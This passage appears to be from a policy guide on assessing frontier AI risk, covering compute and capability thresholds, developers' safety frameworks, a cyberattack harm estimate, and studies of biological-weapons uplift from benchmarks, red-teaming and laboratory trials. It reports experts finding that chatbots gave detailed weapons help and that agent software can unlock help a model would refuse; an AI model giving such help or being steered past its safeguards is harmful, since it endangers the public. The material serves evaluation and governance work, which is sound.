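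Training compute also doesn't measure what a biological model has learned. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. If they had replaced some of the other sequences with those genomes, the formula would have given the same number, but the model might have posed a very different risk. Assessors of biological models therefore need to look at the training data and the tasks the model can perform.

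Tests of company size also have gaps. The FRONTIER Act places a developer in a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending figure. A laboratory that had raised $15 billion from investors, spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. King calls this a loophole and recommends that meeting either figure be enough to place a developer in the very large tier. A laboratory without revenue would also stay out of the large tier, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to report on its models and any serious incidents if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

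King's change could bring in some companies for the wrong reason, because the bill counts all gross revenue. A retailer with $5 billion in sales that trained a single model above the compute threshold would enter the highest tier. Anthropic's proposal also lets a developer qualify by revenue or spending, but it counts only revenue from AI, so it would cover a rich AI laboratory and probably leave out the retailer.

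### A reason to test, or a verdict on the model?

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research laboratory, made the broadest criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody has shown that models become dangerous at a particular amount of compute. She points out that small models often outperform much larger ones released only a little earlier. Better data, distillation and extra compute at run time all weaken the link between training compute and capability. She recommends that governments let any threshold move as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

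Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter because it correlates with capability, is available early, is cheap to measure, and can be verified by outsiders. They argue that exceeding a compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that governments should choose safeguards based on the test results rather than on compute alone. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

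This defence works well against the complaint that compute lines catch harmless models. If a large model is harmless, its developer has lost only the time and money spent on some tests, which is little compared with the cost of training. The defence works less well for dangerous models below the line. When a filter is used only to decide which models to test, nobody has a reason to test the ones it misses, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses one of them. Heim and Koessler recognise part of this problem and recommend that regulators update the lines and add other measures as the technology develops.

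A government can reduce the problem by adding another way for smaller models to become subject to testing, as the EU does by letting the Commission designate them. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, but King suggests that a model should also qualify if it scores high enough on any of a set of benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. A benchmark could identify an efficient or distilled model that the compute threshold missed, but only after training. The developer of a closed model might also avoid running it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared would happen when legal duties depend on finding a dangerous ability. If the weights are public, the department could run the benchmark itself.

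A general model trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations belongs on an assessor's testing list, but a lower figure is only weak evidence that a model is harmless. That evidence is stronger if the model is far below the threshold, was not distilled from a more capable one, and has no specialised training in biology or intrusion. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold margin below the threshold would last a little over two years.

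## Writing a capability threshold

Training compute can help an assessor decide which models to test, but the test results mean little until someone has decided what level of capability is too high. A capability threshold sets that level in advance by describing an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or limits on release once a model has it. Developers write most of these thresholds themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found them in nine of the twelve safety policies that developers had published by December 2025.

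Governments have started to ask for thresholds too, including in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, neither of which prescribes the wording. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. The EU code asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### From a harm to a test

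A threshold starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use an AI model to cause a particular harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for harm to follow. An assessor can do this in six steps:

1. Choose a harm and its scale.
2. Name the actor and their skill.
3. State the baseline.
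4. Find the step that now stops the actor.
5. Describe the help that would get the actor past it.
6. Name the test that would show whether the model can give that help.

Developers already differ on the first step, deciding which dangers are relevant. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions a danger must meet before OpenAI treats it as relevant: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the list practical, but could exclude a serious one that nobody yet knows how to test for.

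OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU code, covers the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. An attack that killed 200 people would be well above OpenAI's figure and far below Anthropic's.

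Suppose an assessor is worried about ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. The harm might be an attack that closes a region's hospitals and costs more than $1 billion. The actor might be a small criminal gang that can run ready-made tools but has no expert hacker. The baseline is what this gang could achieve with a search engine, the tools it can buy and, say, the AI models of 2023.

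The gang may manage to infect one computer and then get stuck, because taking over a whole network requires an expert. A model that could do the expert's part with little guidance would remove this obstacle. One that only wrote better scam emails might not, since the gang can already get that far. The assessor could use a simulated hospital network as the test, fixing the number of attempts and the model's computing budget beforehand. The threshold might then read:

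> A team using the model, with no expert intruder among its members, takes over the simulated network in at least 30 per cent of attempts. A similar team using only 2023 tools succeeds in no more than 10 per cent.

Someone would have to defend the choice of 30 per cent, but two assessors who disagreed about the model could settle the matter by running the same test.

### How three developers word their thresholds

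*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds. Some of the wording it uses was already out of date when the paper was dated, 20 July 2026. For biology, it uses version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 in May. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the new text.

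OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting this document, but no new version seems to have followed. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats most of version 2's wording for biology and cyber. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025, which the company may have revised since.

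Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower biological threshold, mainly for known weapons, and an upper one, mainly for novel weapons. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical". OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model even during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

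| Threshold | Ability or outcome? | Actor | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Ability to help people make and use them | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | "Catastrophic" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Ability to replace scarce experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
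| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Ability to help people create known threats | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Ability to help create a novel threat, or to produce a threat without human help | An expert, or nobody | None stated | "Highly dangerous" for novel threats |
| Google DeepMind, biology and other weapons of mass destruction | Outcome: additional expected harm | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe" |
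| OpenAI, High, cyber | Ability to automate attacks, or to find and exploit flaws | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Ability to attack well-defended systems without guidance | None needed beyond setting a goal | None stated | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Outcome: additional expected harm | None stated | No generative AI | "Severe" |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | | | |

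Testers can look for an ability before release, but an outcome also depends on what attackers and defenders do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model might find and exploit flaws automatically, but defenders might repair them quickly enough to prevent severe harm.

Anthropic once stated in its policy that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category, and it is still missing from version 3.4. Anthropic continues to test its models' cyber abilities, but no result would require stronger safeguards under the policy. In April 2026 an Anthropic model outperformed an OpenAI model on the same simulated attack, yet only the OpenAI model crossed a cyber threshold in its developer's policy.

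The actor is easy to misread even when a developer names one. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. Under Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, someone with a science or engineering education would be "medium-skilled", and low-skilled actors are a separate category. Microsoft rates meaningful help with a known weapon as High if it goes to medium-skilled actors, and as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled ones. OpenAI's cyber wording originally named no actor, but the Frontier Governance Framework now refers to uplift for "small organizations".

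A baseline tied to a particular year stops the standard from drifting. If the baseline always included last year's models, each new model might add only a little, and developers could reach a very dangerous ability through a series of small steps without ever crossing a threshold. But a model may cross a fixed threshold when anyone can already download a rival that gives the same help, and restricting the new model would then prevent little harm. An assessor can use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current baseline to decide what restricting it would achieve.

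### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Google DeepMind's wording is close to a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A complete risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than $1 billion a year to expected losses from cybercrime. This addresses what people care about, and it takes account of who has access to the model and how well defenders respond. But someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, because testing a model cannot measure the added losses.

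*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses risk estimates to choose which abilities should trigger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions depend mainly on those abilities, because testers can check them more reliably than they can estimate risk. The risk estimates only need to be good enough to show roughly where the capability threshold should go.

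### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues try this approach for cyberattacks. Their model has three parts:

- expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success
- added harm = expected harm with the AI model − expected harm without it
- harm under a release condition = added harm with public access × exposure

Exposure is 1 when the public can use the model through an API, lower when the developer restricts access, and higher when the developer publishes the weights.

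The starting point is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each. Two of the ten show the method:

| | Stealing accounts through fake messages | Ransomware against large firms |
|---|---|---|
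| Attempts a year without the model | 80 million | 50,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $4 million |
| **Expected harm without the model** | **$80 billion** | **$100 billion** |
| Extra attempts with the model | 16 million | 5,000 |
| Chance of success for extra attempts | 12% | 60% |
| **Added harm** | **$19.2 billion** | **$12 billion** |

All ten kinds of attack together come to $67.9 billion a year in added harm with public access. The estimates for other release conditions vary enormously:

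| Release condition | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level under public access. The trusted-access figure is below this limit largely because the model assumes identity checks would keep out almost all low-skilled criminals. Anterola and colleagues treat 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors to check and don't claim any existing scheme achieves it.

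The inputs are mostly their own assumptions, or "priors". They chose the figures for each kind of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they cite no measurements for the exposure values. The total has a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As it increases across this range, the added harm with public access rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the exposure target falls from about 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

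The $1 billion limit and the $67.9 billion total also cover different things. In SB 53, the limit refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. Almost three-quarters of that total comes from common crimes such as scams and stolen accounts. At $10,000 each, it would take 100,000 stolen accounts to reach $1 billion, and no single theft would come close. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

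Some of the simplifications make the estimate too high and others make it too low. The model leaves out the benefit of AI to defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain. But the calculation also leaves out any help AI gives existing attackers, because it counts only extra attempts. If all ransomware attempts against large firms succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the added harm in that column would be $32 billion, not $12 billion.

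A more serious problem is that the estimate doesn't show where to set the threshold. Under the same assumptions, a model that failed every run of the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the reference figure, and one that succeeded in two runs out of ten would add $55.9 billion. The figures therefore support caution about public access to all these models, but they give no particular reason to set the threshold at the first success.

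Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at completing the whole simulated attack, and they concede that their reason doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model had done this before 2026, so they treat the first success as a real change in ability. Their proposed threshold is more specific than most published ones. It names the test and fixes the model's budget at 100 million tokens, because models do better when they can process more text.

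Anterola and colleagues also try to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but their rule still allows it. A model crosses the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval around its success rate is above zero. They use a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten runs, for example, gives an interval from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The rule could instead require the lower end to exceed 5 per cent, which would take three successes in ten. Someone would then have to justify the 5 per cent, and they chose zero partly to avoid that kind of dispute.

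### Why biology has no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with harm counted in casualties, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers into it. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can compare an estimate with records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts a year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often people complete every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can make careful estimates, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

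They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. How much a model raises the overall chance depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack had three stages with chances of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The chance of completing all three would be 0.8 per cent. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 1 per cent, because that stage was already likely to succeed. A model that doubled the chance of completing the second stage would raise it to 1.6 per cent.

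AI models currently help most with information, but several later stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill, so the models may barely raise the overall chance of success. However, a difficult stage is a weaker barrier if there are several ways to complete it. Two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would give a 19 per cent chance of completing that stage. Anterola and colleagues also expect better design tools and laboratory automation to weaken the practical barriers over time.

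A usable threshold would need a test that covers the whole chain, that independent groups have validated, and that current models don't already get top scores on. Anterola and colleagues found no test with all three properties, so they could only describe the threshold they would like to have. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The improvement would have to come mainly from the stages that now stop people.

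A model could stay below even this threshold and still help with an attack that counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The threshold is meant for attacks with mass casualties, while the law applies to attacks that kill more than 50 people.

### Where the wording fails

Anthropic's old threshold for novel weapons referred to models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced expert teams. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic admitted that this wording, taken literally, already described many models. A model that summarises papers well can save a research team weeks, which is significant help by any ordinary standard, but that doesn't mean the team can now make a weapon it couldn't make before. Anthropic relied on what the policy was intended to cover when it judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

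The version in force since May is much better. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Footnotes in Anthropic's policy describe the team, compare its options with those it would have if only the AI models of 2023 existed, and put the number of suitable specialists in the hundreds. The wording now identifies the obstacle and the help that would remove it, which are the fourth and fifth steps in the list above. Anthropic hasn't made the same change to CB-1, which still refers to significant help and states no baseline, although the company has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold.

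OpenAI's cyber wording has a different weakness. A model reaches the High level by "automating" either attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. Security engineers could disagree about which company networks are reasonably hardened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the threshold vague and objects that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. A model that helped a gang break into five times as many companies might not reach the High level if the gang's members still directed every attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical level more plainly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

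Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's names a test with a published pass mark. OpenAI sets performance levels for some tests in advance, but its framework doesn't list them, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy in 2024. It argued that fixed tests may miss new dangers or turn out to be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons to keep tests out of a policy that is slow to amend, but a developer could still publish a dated list of tests and pass marks before it tests each model, then explain any departure from it.

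A test that every company can run may still be a poor test of misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help companies compare models' general progress, but like training compute, it is a poor guide to any single skill.

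Vague wording also makes a threshold harder to enforce. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies. Regulators can hold a developer to a precise threshold, but a developer that promises to act on "significant" help can dispute whether the threshold was crossed. Unless regulators set a minimum standard for the wording, a developer takes on more legal risk by writing a precise threshold than a vague one.

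## Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons

Developers' thresholds for biological risk mostly depend on how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Nobody can measure this directly, because test participants would have to make weapons, so assessors have to estimate it from partial tests.

Testers mainly use four methods:

- knowledge benchmarks: the model answers a fixed set of questions with known answers
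- expert red-teaming: specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge its answers
- planning trials: people write plans with or without the model, and experts grade them
- laboratory trials: people with or without the model attempt safe experiments that need similar skills

The methods further down the list resemble a real attack more closely, but they take longer. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but the largest laboratory trial so far took four people more than a year to organise and run, according to one of them (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

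### Knowledge benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the best-known biological benchmarks. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote its 322 questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues, so they would probably do better in their own laboratories.

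A low score on a test like this is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. Developers relied on such evidence until early 2025, when models began to outperform experts. METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to rule out a risk. A high score is harder to interpret, partly because each test covers little. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio designs each test to measure a single ability, then combines several to cover a particular kind of attack.

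A model's own score also doesn't show how much the model would help a user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions and computer exercises from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some worked with several mid-2025 models and others with the internet alone, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. People with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores existed.

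This is strong evidence of uplift on computer-based tasks, but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored only 28 per cent, though this was above the experts' average.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming is more flexible than a benchmark because the tester can ask follow-up questions. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. The experts said several widely available chatbots had given them detailed help with questions about weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A chatbot that does this reliably might help a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

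Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and did not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on what people could do without the model. An expert needs only one example to show that a model will give a certain kind of answer, but without a control group, nobody knows what the same expert would have found with a search engine. The expert also has years of training and can discard wrong answers that a novice might follow.

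### Planning trials on paper

Planning trials add a control group without access to the model. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an early trial with models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models are now long out of date.

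Anthropic later tested whether its models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times from this work. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can greatly change the result, so the 2.53 figure is much less precise than it looks.

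Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger trial at Amazon, with about 530 participants. Most had taken a relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for a fictional attacker in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Gupta and colleagues divided them into three groups:

- Crossover: planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second
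- Control: planned without the model on the first day only
- Treatment: planned with the model on the first day only

This design separately measures *generative uplift*, the improvement when people use the model to write a plan from scratch, and *revisionist uplift*, the improvement when they use it to revise a plan they already have. Experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of quality rose in both comparisons, each time by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale.

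| Field | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The most useful comparison is between the chemical and radiological results. Experts rated the model's instruction almost equally highly in the two fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count. An assessor who judged only the quality of the answers would have missed this difference. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the revised model stayed below the limits in a repeat test.

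The revisionist comparison had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from extra time and practice. Requiring generative uplift as well guards against a false alarm from this cause. That requirement could also miss a real danger, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little to improve existing ones would not meet the test for material uplift. In at least one field, the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions.

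The biological result therefore shows that this model did not meet a demanding standard, but it does not rule out that the model gave some help. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts also had to predict how well they would work.

Some developers have run planning trials with 2026 models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 20 novices, ten per model, in which 17 scored zero. This is mildly reassuring about novices, but a test that nearly everyone fails can't show whether one model is more helpful than another. Trained people may do better. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos Preview that biologists with PhDs wrote better plans with a model than with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully viable.

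### Trials in a physical laboratory

A good plan is of little use to someone who lacks the laboratory skills to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model completed a harmless three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

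If the model made no difference, its users would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and don't claim to have measured the size of the effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial at Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran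 without the safety filters that normally stop dangerous biological answers.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main question, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many participants would complete a core sequence of three tasks.

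| Core sequence completed | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, they expected the models to more than double the completion rate, but the group with models had one fewer success than the group without them. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

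### Why the null result does not rule out uplift

Only nine people across both groups completed the core sequence, so one more success in the group with models would have made the totals equal. The observed completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

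A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the other group would succeed. So few did that the power was far lower. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

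The trial rules out some larger effects under these conditions. If people with models had a 27 per cent chance of finishing, as the forecasters predicted, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials.

Other results from the trial suggest that models gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). It is significant among participants who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but excluding the others loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people with models than without completed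 the step.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success in a typical single task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any improvement was 85.5 per cent. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had registered in advance. Modest uplift is still a better reading of the trial than no uplift.

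The trial may make novices look more or less capable than they would be in reality. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas a determined person could take much longer.

### How high scores and weak uplift can coexist

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues, using many of the same models, found no significant gain in the core laboratory work. The usual explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, or skill that people learn by doing and watching rather than reading, such as how to ride a bicycle.

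The trials provide some support for this. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. During preparations for the Los Alamos study, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, warns against relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on careful handling, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Completing the whole sequence was much harder, so inexperience still seems to delay people, even if it doesn't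 stop all of them.

Bad advice was another obstacle. The November 2026 SecureBio and RAND reanalysis *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) compared participants' chats with their laboratory notebooks for one task. Before any practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, so poor practical skill seemed to explain most of the failures.

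The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. The 12 successes were therefore 41 per cent of those who could have succeeded. If a better model had given all 60 a correct plan and the same share had carried it out, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work, but it shows that a few wrong answers could greatly affect the result.

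Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested this with 2026 models, so the Active Site result may understate what a novice could do with current ones.

Users also fail to get the most out of a model. In the Active Site trial, everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, which can help a model identify why an experiment is failing. Encouraging heavier use might not have helped, however, because people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were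 wrong". A novice could lose a week to an error that an expert might notice immediately.

The design of the tests also makes their results hard to interpret. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may describe the same problem badly or not notice it. On many benchmarks, once models score above experts, higher scores reveal little about how much more a user could do. Tasks in laboratory trials can be so hard that almost nobody finishes them, in which case the completion rate can't show moderate help from a model.

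Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because any success with AI would stand out. This works well if the model helps a great deal. To detect smaller effects, testers also need to record progress at each stage, as Hong and colleagues did.

### Biological design tools

Most of these tests are designed for models that give advice in words. A biological design tool, such as case D in the earlier screen, may instead return a protein sequence or a score, so a virology exam would not be a sensible test for it. A trial with novices could also be misleading, because they might not know what to ask for or how to recognise a useful result. The tool could look harmless in that trial and still help a specialist with a laboratory do something they could not do before.

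Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford, used Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, according to SFist. Hie said that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but that they could also create new toxins. An assessor therefore needs to know which functions the tool can design for and how much better it is than specialists' existing tools.

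Testers could begin by asking the tool to predict the properties of harmless molecules that its developer had kept out of the training data. If it did no better than older tools, it would probably add little to what people can already do. If it did much better, a laboratory could make some harmless designs and check whether they worked, since a design that looks good on a computer may fail in a cell. Testers should not make dangerous designs, so they would have to judge how well success with a harmless molecule predicts success with a harmful one.

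The next stage would be a trial comparing specialists who use the new tool on a safe design problem with specialists who work without it. Both groups should keep their usual software, since that is their baseline. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has solved the problem before. The testers could count the working designs each group produces in a fixed time, or the attempts it needs to produce one.

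Novices still matter, because a general model may operate the tool for them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some design work by themselves, which gives more people access to specialised tools. Agents also let experts try far more designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, adds that the software around a model can enable help that the model alone would refuse. Testers should therefore examine a design tool both by itself and with a capable agent, and repeat the combined test when better agents appear, even if the tool hasn't changed.

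## Testing whether a model helps with malware and network attacks

A network attack happens mostly on computers, where an AI agent can do the work itself, while making a biological weapon takes laboratory work. Testers can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and count how often it succeeds, without harming anyone. This makes cyber abilities easier to measure than biological ones, though harder to divide into safe and unsafe.

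Defenders spend much of their time on work that resembles an attack. They search programs for flaws and write test exploits, which are small programs that prove a flaw is real, so that software firms know what to repair first. They also take malware apart to learn what it does and how to remove it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model it released in April 2026, describes such work as critical for defenders and useful to attackers.

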